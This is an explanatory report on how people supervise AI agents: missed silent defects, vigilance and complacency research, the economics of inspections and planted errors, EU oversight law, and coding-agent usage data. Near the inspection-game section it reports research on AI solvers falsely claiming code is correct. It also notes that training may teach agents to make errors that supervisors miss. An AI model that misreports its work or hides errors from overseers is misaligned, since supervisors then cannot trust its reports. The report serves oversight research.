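Most participants made an effort. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace all 71 attempts at silent-defect tasks, and recorded where each one ended.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
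| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts. General checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code, account for the largest share of failures, 23 of 43. Two researchers who sorted the same sample of messages into these categories agreed on 75% of it, so the boundaries between neighbouring categories are approximate.

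The billing task shows why a general check can be worthless. The program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. If A is the sum of approved charges and R the sum of refunds, then

correct total = A − R

The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, so

agent's total = A

The two totals differ by exactly R. They are identical for every test that contains no refund, however many such tests someone runs. Some invented amounts make this concrete:

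| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Testing with a cancelled charge is sensible, since cancellations are among the requirements, but it can't reveal the defect. A single test with a refund reveals it, provided the user expects a total of zero. A user who only looks for a plausible number might see $50 next to a $50 charge and accept it. Across the six tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts and failed to recognise it in five.

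Many participants also delegated part of the checking. One copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual inputs. Another asked it to write tests, then ran them. This can work, but an agent that handled refunds wrongly in the code may repeat the mistake in the tests. One participant who succeeded had noticed that the supplied example for the tags task contained no tags that differed only in capitalization, and tested that requirement separately.

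Participants made an extra check in about 92% of attempts in both rounds, so more frequent checking explains little of the improvement in the second. Among attempts that produced evidence of the defect, participants recognised the defect in 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They may have learned what to look for, or they may have become suspicious. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that there "might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly objected to correct code, so it is unclear whether participants became better at telling good code from bad or just more inclined to find fault.

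The results suggest what a useful display would contain, although the study did not compare displays. A count of completed tests would have made most of the 23 general checks look like diligent oversight, whereas a line such as "No test includes a refund" would have shown what the tests missed. Dissanayake and colleagues propose showing what a passing check establishes and which requirements remain untested, but they haven't tried it. A person or program would still have to work out which requirements the tests covered, and could get this wrong.

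### Unstated goals and expensive checks

All the requirements in the programming experiment were written down, and participants could reopen the list at any time. Everyday requests are less complete. If a manager asks for "a billing total" and never mentions refunds, no test derived from the request will cover refunds, and the agent can meet every stated requirement yet still produce the wrong total. The manager may be the only person who could recognise the error. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which failures arose from mismatches between what developers intended and what agents understood, built or reported.

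The manager needs to see the interpretation itself, such as "Refunds do not affect the total", as with the residency assumption in the aquarium task. Showing the interpretation still can't settle a question that users haven't decided for themselves, such as which day's aquarium price to use.

The effort needed to check an agent's answer also varies by task. A good check takes much less work than doing the task again. If an agent names a film that meets a set of criteria, the user can look up that one film, and a link to the source makes this very quick. But if the agent reports that no such film exists, the user has to repeat much of the search, and no single link can make that quick.

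The effort needed to check an agent's work also depends on who is checking. For an expert, reading a short function may be the easiest check, while a beginner would first have to learn what the function does. Even people who could check may reasonably decide it isn't worth their time. One participant in the programming study accepted the agent's code because reproducing the work independently would have taken too long. Another understood the expected output but not all of the code, and relied on the tests. These are a few interview remarks, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

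### After a visible failure

Several participants in the programming study said an obvious failure had made them check later work more carefully. If so, a display could direct attention to the work that follows a known failure. The data weakly support this idea.

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants solved 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they solved 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that renewed attention fades quickly, but call it suggestive rather than conclusive. The second group contains only six people, with up to two attempts each. A test that treats each person as one unit gives p = 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

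A temporary boost from seeing a visible failure wouldn't explain the drop to 9%. If the boost faded, performance should return to roughly the level of participants who met the silent defect before the visible one in a round, who solved about 39%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, but six people who happened to be weaker at these tasks would produce the same pattern. Overall, the solve rate was nearly the same for participants who met the silent defect before the visible one (39%) and those who met it afterwards (40%).

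### Watching for something rare

Two-thirds of the agent's first versions in this experiment were faulty, and few people would keep using an agent like that. The supervisor of a good agent mostly sees correct work, and older research suggests that this makes the remaining errors harder to catch, even for people who want to catch them.

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes Mackworth's best-known experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank circle, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements.

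Participants' performance fell after the first half hour of a two-hour session and stayed low. A 30-minute break restored it completely. Telling participants that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, made no difference. Psychologists call this loss of performance over time the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, puts the initial fall in accuracy at about 10%, with a slower decline afterwards.

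Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watch for signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers found that observers had raised their threshold for reporting a signal and another pair found that observers had become less sensitive to it. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have turned away. People report fewer signals in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer evidence helps someone who can't distinguish the signal, but not someone who isn't looking. Klein and Feltmate note that interruptions and feedback on performance reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments.

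A supervisor who watches an agent's browser for an hour is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants, who had to be watching at the right second to catch a skipped step. A display can change this a great deal by keeping a trace that the supervisor can check later. The agent can also stop and ask before an action that is hard to undo, which interrupts the watching at a useful moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when these are stronger, last longer and appear in a predictable place, and worse when many unimportant events surround them. A live list with one line per click is full of unimportant events, so grouping the clicks and keeping warnings in a fixed place should help, as long as the program can recognise what deserves a warning. It could do that for a payment or a deleted file, but probably not for an ignored refund.

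### Relying on automation that usually works

The radar observers had only one job, but people who use agents usually have others. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked the system's output at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job.

Human factors researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992) with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. The researchers told them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever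 it missed. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions.

For one group, the program's reliability stayed the same, with the program catching 14 malfunctions per block (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The group with changing reliability soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the program missed. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low and was significantly worse from the second block on. When the program stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, this group improved but never caught up with the other.

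*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in total. People using automation with constant reliability did about equally badly whether they had two failures to catch per block or seven. Within that range, whether the automation's reliability was constant mattered more than how rarely it failed. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

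Complacency is therefore harder for a dashboard to fix than the vigilance decrement. A dashboard can't take away a supervisor's other work, and employers often buy agents so that people can do other work in the meantime. A standing notice that the agent can make mistakes is unlikely to help much, since the participants in the flight simulation already knew this about the program. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. A display can, however, set aside time for checking, for instance by holding a finished task until someone has reviewed it with nothing else on the screen. That would bring the supervisor closer to the single-task condition, where people did well, though researchers would have to test whether the effect carries over.

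An agent's reliability can also change without anyone noticing, for instance after its maker updates the underlying model. Tan et al. call this silent reliability degradation and note that operators must infer it from a few scattered errors while doing their task. A dashboard could chart the agent's error rate over time, but the chart would include only errors that somebody has found. If supervisors become complacent and find fewer errors, the recorded error rate falls and the agent appears to improve.

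### Looking for errors that are hardly ever there

Reviewing finished work is more like screening bags at an airport than watching a radar display, because the reviewer can take time over each item. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, vigilance experiments use signals that disappear, whereas people who screen medical images can look at each one for as long as they like. But they, too, miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare.

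Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. This low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

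Fewer errors can get through in total even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. Among 1,000 images, 7% of 500 targets is 35 misses, while 30% of 10 targets is only 3. Replacing a bad agent with a good one would also reduce the number of errors that reach the customer, though the human reviewer would contribute less. An employer who measured a 7% miss rate in training, with plenty of planted errors, would be wrong to expect the same rate from someone reviewing an agent that is right 99% of the time. The programming experiment has the same weakness, since one task in three contained a silent defect. The 51% its participants achieved in the second round may well be higher than they would achieve in an ordinary month.

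People may miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing here" and do it too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a response bias that shortens the search. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, attributes most of the misses to lapses in attention.

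Attempts to remove the low prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told participants whether they had answered correctly, but this also raised false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* report that greater motivation and rewards can also reduce the effect.

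An employer could copy the successful method by mixing runs with known errors into the review queue and telling supervisors afterwards which ones they missed. This may not work as well for agents and would need a trial, because finding a flaw in a long record takes reasoning as well as searching. It also takes review time that might be better spent on a second reviewer. In breast screening, inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

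A dashboard could also change how rare errors are among the runs that people review. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 10 of them faulty, and a program selects 50 suspicious runs, including 8 of the faulty ones. About one in six of the selected runs is faulty, instead of one in a hundred, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker for a supervisor who reviews them. The other two faulty runs, probably the silent defects, are among the 950 that the program did not select. Only one in 475 of those runs is faulty, so a supervisor who checks them is even less likely to notice the faults than before.

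## Incentives to check an agent's work

Whether supervisors check an agent's work depends partly on what they stand to gain. A supervisor who never opens the 950 runs that a program didn't flag may have sensibly decided that finding two faulty ones isn't worth weeks of reading.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's work contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check, mostly the supervisor's time.

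In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 2% of its runs wrong, checks find 40% of those errors, each error found saves $500, and each check costs $5. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.4 × $500 = $4, so each check loses $1 on average. Checking would be worthwhile if a quicker display cut the cost to $3, or if a clearer one raised detection to 60% and the expected gain to $6.

This assumes that the person who checks also pays for the error. An employee who reviews an agent's invoices rarely loses $500 when one is wrong. If they bear a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a worse appraisal, neither display is enough:

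| Display | Cost of a check | Expected gain, full loss | Expected gain, a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $5 | $4 | $0.40 |
| Quicker | $3 | $4 | $0.40 |
| Clearer | $5 | $6 | $0.60 |

At $50 an hour, $5 pays for six minutes of this employee's time, and 40 cents pays for about half a minute. The employee therefore has a reason to glance at the result but not to open the trace.

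L covers only the part of the loss that a check can still prevent. If the agent has already sent a wrong invoice, finding the mistake may save little, so the same check can be worth making before the agent acts but not afterwards.

People seem to roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's work against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that overreliance fell when a larger bonus depended on doing the task properly, and rose when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. The paper concludes that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice".

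Objecting to an error also takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people whether an AI had read the right greenhouse gas figure from a company's table. The researchers had written the supposed AI answers themselves and put errors in some. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group objected less often to both wrong and right figures. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them better at telling right figures from wrong ones. A dashboard that requires a written explanation for every rejected run might well have the same effect.

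### Why better agents get less checking

In the invoice example, checking breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. A supervisor who bore the full loss would check every run if the agent's error rate were 3% and none if it were 2%.

Real supervisors can also vary how long they look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice with a formula from wartime search theory. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ). The chance that a run contains an error and the supervisor still hasn't found it is therefore p × e^(−t/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a chance of about 1/κ. With L also measured in minutes, it pays to continue until

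p × e^(−t/κ) = κ / L

The left side is the share of runs whose errors get through. The right side doesn't contain p, so if the supervisor checks for the ideal length of time, that share is the same whether the agent is mediocre or good.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. L is then 590 minutes and κ / L is about 0.85%. The formula gives these results for four agents:

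| Runs with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed | Runs still faulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

Replacing the first agent with the second saves eight minutes per run but doesn't benefit the customer. The supervisor also misses 42% of the errors instead of 8%. Checking less is the right decision here, though it would look like complacency to anyone who measured only the miss rate. Even observers who are willing to check miss more errors when errors are rare, so in practice this effect presumably adds to the effect of checking less.

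The exact constancy depends on a steady search finding errors at a steady rate, and Lijo notes that it fails for other patterns of search. The model is also not supported by data on people. But the general result that better agents are checked less follows from the inequality at the start alone.

Less checking is reasonable as long as the supervisor knows the error rate. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its runs wrong but the supervisor believes the figure is 1%. The supervisor then checks for less than a minute instead of twelve and lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo calculates that this saves about 12 minutes of checking per run but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. Supervisors who are unsure of the error rate should therefore err towards overestimating it.

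Supervisors also need a lot of evidence before they stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a supervisor would have to check 352 runs thoroughly and find no errors. An update to the underlying model could make that evidence worthless. The average error rate can also mislead, because an agent that gets 99% of invoices right may still get most refund invoices wrong. A supervisor who relied on the average would then skip the invoices that need checking.

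An experiment with recruiters suggests that people can cut back on checking too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of higher- or lower-quality AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. Overtrust is a plausible explanation, because a calibrated supervisor in Lijo's model never does worse with a better agent. However, the model leaves out the recruiters' own knowledge. The experiment used much older AI than today's agents, but the incentive to put in less effort has, if anything, grown since then.

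Lijo also tested overtrust in an AI reviewer that checked figures in another model's briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none, so handing the checking to another AI doesn't remove overtrust. The test used one model whose prompt spelled out the costs, which makes it weak evidence about people.

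### When the inspected party reacts

So far p has been fixed, but a human worker who knows about the checks can change it. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one party can break a rule and another can spend resources to find out whether it did.

Suppose a worker gains $20 by cutting a corner and loses $100 if an inspector catches them. An inspection costs the inspector $5 and always reveals a violation if there is one, which earns the inspector $50. If the inspector never inspects, the worker cuts the corner every time. Inspecting is then profitable, so the inspector starts inspecting everything. The worker stops cutting the corner, so the inspector finds nothing and stops inspecting, and the worker starts cutting the corner again.

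Neither can gain by changing course only if both are unpredictable. The inspector has to inspect just often enough that cutting the corner brings the worker no net gain:

inspection rate × $100 = $20, so the inspection rate is 20%

The worker has to break the rule just often enough that an inspection exactly pays for itself:

violation rate × $50 = $5, so the violation rate is 10%

If the penalty doubles to $200, an inspection rate of 10% is enough to deter the worker, so inspections fall by half. The violation rate stays at 10% because the worker's penalty doesn't appear in the second equation. To reduce violations, the employer would have to change the inspector's incentives. Doubling the reward for a catch to $100 cuts the violation rate to 5%, and a display that made inspections cheaper would also reduce it.

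In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this game to two AI models, one that solves programming problems and one that audits the solutions. In their version, the auditor is also penalized for challenging correct work, and a larger penalty for these false alarms leads to more misconduct. They note that the two models don't reliably settle at the balanced rates, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. With a small model, this reduced false claims that code was correct by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. The game applies here because training could change both models' behaviour.

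A finished agent that makes 20 errors in 1,000 runs will make them whether the user inspects every run or none. A human worker, by contrast, may take care over every run if they expect one in five to be inspected. Inspecting a random fifth of the agent's runs, with a 40% chance of detecting each error, would catch 1.6 of the 20 errors on average.

The supervisor also has less need to be unpredictable. They can announce that they will inspect all refunds and nothing else, and the agent won't respond by hiding its mistakes in ordinary invoices. This is a reason to check the riskiest runs, plus a small random sample to keep the estimate of the error rate unbiased.

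How far AI agents respond to incentives is not entirely settled. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that offering a language model $0.50 per correct answer in the prompt made no difference to its performance, and attributes this to models having no effort to hold back. But Lijo's AI reviewer checked more figures when the stated error rate was higher, and switched near the point where the costs in its prompt made checking worthwhile. The results probably differ because the reviewer could choose how many figures to look up, as many agents can. Telling an agent that errors are expensive might therefore make it check more of its own work, even though promising it money may be useless.

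Developers can also feed the errors that supervisors find back into training, so that a later version of the agent responds to the checks even if the present one doesn't. But training that penalises only these errors may favour ones that supervisors miss. Kolt (2025) argues more broadly in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act too fast for people to follow.

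### Planting errors to keep supervisors attentive

A monitor rewarded for finding violations has little reason to look when they are rare. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed that the owner of a firm secretly ask the worker to break the rules now and then, and pay the monitor for reporting these violations. The monitor can't tell a staged violation from a real one, so they have to watch for both.

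With AI agents, nobody has to ask the worker, since an employer can mix known errors into the review queue. In the invoice example with the quicker display, the employee who bears a tenth of the loss gains $0.40 from a check that costs them $3. They need another $2.60. If 5% of the runs in the queue contain a planted error and a check finds 40% of these, the bonus for each one found has to be about

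$2.60 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $130

The employer would pay roughly $2.60 in bonuses per run and avoid about $3.40 of its own losses, so the scheme would save the employer slightly more than it pays out, excluding the cost of making the planted errors. At the original cost of $5 it wouldn't, because those checks weren't worth making.

A bonus only for catching faulty runs would also reward people for rejecting everything. To penalize false alarms, the employer needs runs it knows are correct as well as the faulty ones it plants.

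Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software projects pictures of fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. The hit rates are useful for assessing screeners, but showing that the practice helps them find real weapons requires a comparison with screeners who never see projected threats. The experiments on rare targets give the practice only mixed support.

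A fake gun is also much easier to produce than a convincing silent defect. If the employer plants crashes and missing files, supervisors will learn to look for those and will still miss the ignored refund. The employer must be able to withdraw any planted error that the supervisor approves, preferably before the customer receives the invoice.

### Accountability and bonuses

Holding people accountable for their decisions is a cheaper incentive than paying them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other information contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias appears to vary in strength with accountability, the task and the interface.

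*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts do tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine that did had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But experts also know more, so they may have been better at finding errors as well as more willing to look for them.

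Experiments that vary the payment can separate the two. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about visual details in films. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer. In the first two, people could request the advice, while in the third it appeared automatically. The results for participants with AI advice were:

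| Experiment | Total participants | Correct, without and with payment | Declined to answer, without and with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 812 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Study 3 | 843 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Study 4 | 853 | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

These are the clearest gains from payment in the recent experiments. The advice was equally bad in every condition, so paid participants must have relied on it less. They also asked for it less often. In Study 3, for example, they asked 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. But paid participants with AI advice still did much worse than unpaid participants without it, who got 28% right in both Study 2 and Study 3.

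People would soon stop using an agent that is wrong almost every time, so the size of the gain may not carry over to good agents. Participants also had no trace to inspect. The payment made them rely on their own memory of the film, which helps when the AI is almost always wrong but is different from finding an error in its work.

Shaw and Nave also found that incentives reduced deference to faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. In their third experiment, which had 450 participants, the incentive was a 20-cent bonus together with an instant message about whether the answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would tell people that the AI makes mistakes even without a bonus.

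### More effort without better answers

Other bonuses had little or no effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the participants were offered an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the amount was too small, that the top 10% seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The third explanation fits the types of error people caught. They corrected 82% of the figures with a typing error but only 31% of those that were wrong under the reporting rules, which a bonus doesn't teach.

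Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, offered a much larger bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They paid people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and some participants could earn a second hour's pay by getting at least 80% right. The sentences were ones on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

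Among people who worked without the fact-checker, the bonus raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. On the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049), so the bonus probably made them try harder. But the bonus didn't help people who could see the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, and they still accepted its wrong verdicts.

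Changing the display improved accuracy more than the bonus did. People who saw only search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time without a bonus, compared with 67.3% for those without help. Under the cost-benefit rule, the evidence made checking easier or more likely to succeed, while the bonus raised only the reward. This is a reason for an employer with a limited budget to spend it on evidence before bonuses.

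*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes can make overreliance worse. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild, and they could earn a £1.50 bonus that shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50, but this bonus began to shrink below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

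With AI support, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it agreed with more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Copying the AI every time would have given participants a score of 70%, too low to earn the bonus under the stated rules. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. But the sample was small, and the groups differed in the size of the bonus, the target, the story about the disease and a warning on the screen, any of which could have caused the difference.

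*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the least informative result. In the study, 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. Half knew they could earn £6 if another run of the model imitated their way of questioning and this raised that model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Knowing this had no significant effect on their answers, and nobody qualified for the bonus. Because the reward was so remote, we can infer little about what would happen if people were paid for each error they caught.

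Higher stakes seem to help when people could do better by trying harder or by trusting the AI less. They can't do much for someone who has no means of finding the error, because if d is zero, p × d × L is zero however large the loss.

### Who pays for the missed error

Employers often discourage checking without meaning to. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write the same brief. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at working time will prefer the second analyst, and whoever later relies on that analyst's figures will bear the consequences of the errors. A dashboard with tiles for completed runs and hours worked makes this mistake easier, because the time saved appears at once and the loss may appear months later in another department.

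A second reviewer can also weaken the incentive to check. In the invoice example, the first reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.2% before the second review. Even if the second reviewer bears the full loss, their expected gain from a check falls from $4 to $2.40, less than the cost of even the $3 check. If each reviewer assumes that the other is checking carefully, both may skip the check, and the display will still show two approvals. Making one person responsible for a run avoids this, as long as that person has time to check it.

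Outside the firm, the law decides who bears the loss. Gabison and Xian (2025) analyse this under American law in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A company or person who delegates work to an agent could be liable for negligent supervision if they fail to take reasonable care and the agent harms someone else. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the context. Companies that provide agents could instead face strict product liability, under which they would pay for harm caused by a defect however careful they had been.

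One argument for making the provider pay is that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. Users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to fix one they do recognise. Providers object that they can't foresee how customers will use their agents, so they can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian expect the two sides to divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default.

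Who can most easily prevent an error depends on the error. Only the provider can fix a model that keeps generating false prices, but the customer may be the only one who knows that refunds should reduce a bill. A good activity display makes checking easier for the customer, which could strengthen the provider's case that the customer should have caught the error. If a court or an employer accepts an opened dashboard as proof of reasonable care, supervisors will have a much stronger incentive to open it than to read it.

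## Who uses these displays, and who acts on them

A company that says it uses an agent dashboard may only have installed one. A supervisor still has to open it, read beyond the overview and act on what they find. Different people make these decisions for different reasons. A legal department may buy a dashboard that no supervisor asked for, and a supervisor who reads every trace may have no power to stop the agent.

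### Legal duties, audits and the cost of logs

Some companies will install oversight tools because the law requires it. The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act's rule on human oversight, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppliers must enable overseers to monitor the system, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

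The rule doesn't mention dashboards. A trace with a stop button would be an obvious way to meet several of its requirements, but a row of tiles showing session counts would meet hardly any.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a company's high-risk system had storage of session events switched off, as it is by default in GitLab, the company would have to switch it on.

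None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to National Law Review, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the whole part of the Act that contains both articles. An agent that writes code for a company's own website would probably never count as high-risk, so the Act gives many users of coding agents no reason to install anything.

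Even where the duty applies, a company could install a display that formally meets it without making oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing is hard to apply to a requirement like effective oversight. An inspector can see whether there is a stop button, but would need a test such as a planted error to learn whether anyone would press it in time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the awareness duty is also hard to enforce, and criticises its focus on suppliers, which leaves out much of how design and the workplace contribute to overreliance.

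Auditors ask for records, but a dashboard can supply only some of them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to cite an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A dashboard can hold the last of these, but managers have to decide the other four.

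Cost discourages companies from installing these displays. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and several companies would each hold part of the record. Having another AI check the work in real time adds to the cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that one such check added 23% to its computing costs, but later cut this to about 1% by running a cheaper check on everything and the expensive one only on suspicious cases.

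Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend matching monitoring to risk, with much closer attention to an agent that runs compliance checks on loans than to one that summarises meetings. They point out that network security teams learned to log samples, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often agents go wrong, but a one-in-1,000 sample has a 99.9% chance of missing the particular run a customer complains about.

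A company doesn't have to wait for others to adopt a tool for intervening in an agent's actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a tool helps its first user straight away, whereas a shared protocol for communication between agents is useless until both sides adopt it.

These sources explain why a company might install a dashboard or decide against it. They are legal texts, professional advice and argument, not data on what companies have done, so we can't tell from them whether the law or the cost of logging has more influence.

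### How supervision changes with experience

The makers of coding agents have much better data on what supervisors do while an agent runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code then asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

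| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it also means the extra interruptions don't necessarily show closer attention, because someone who used to reject an action at a prompt now has to interrupt to stop it. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favourably, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

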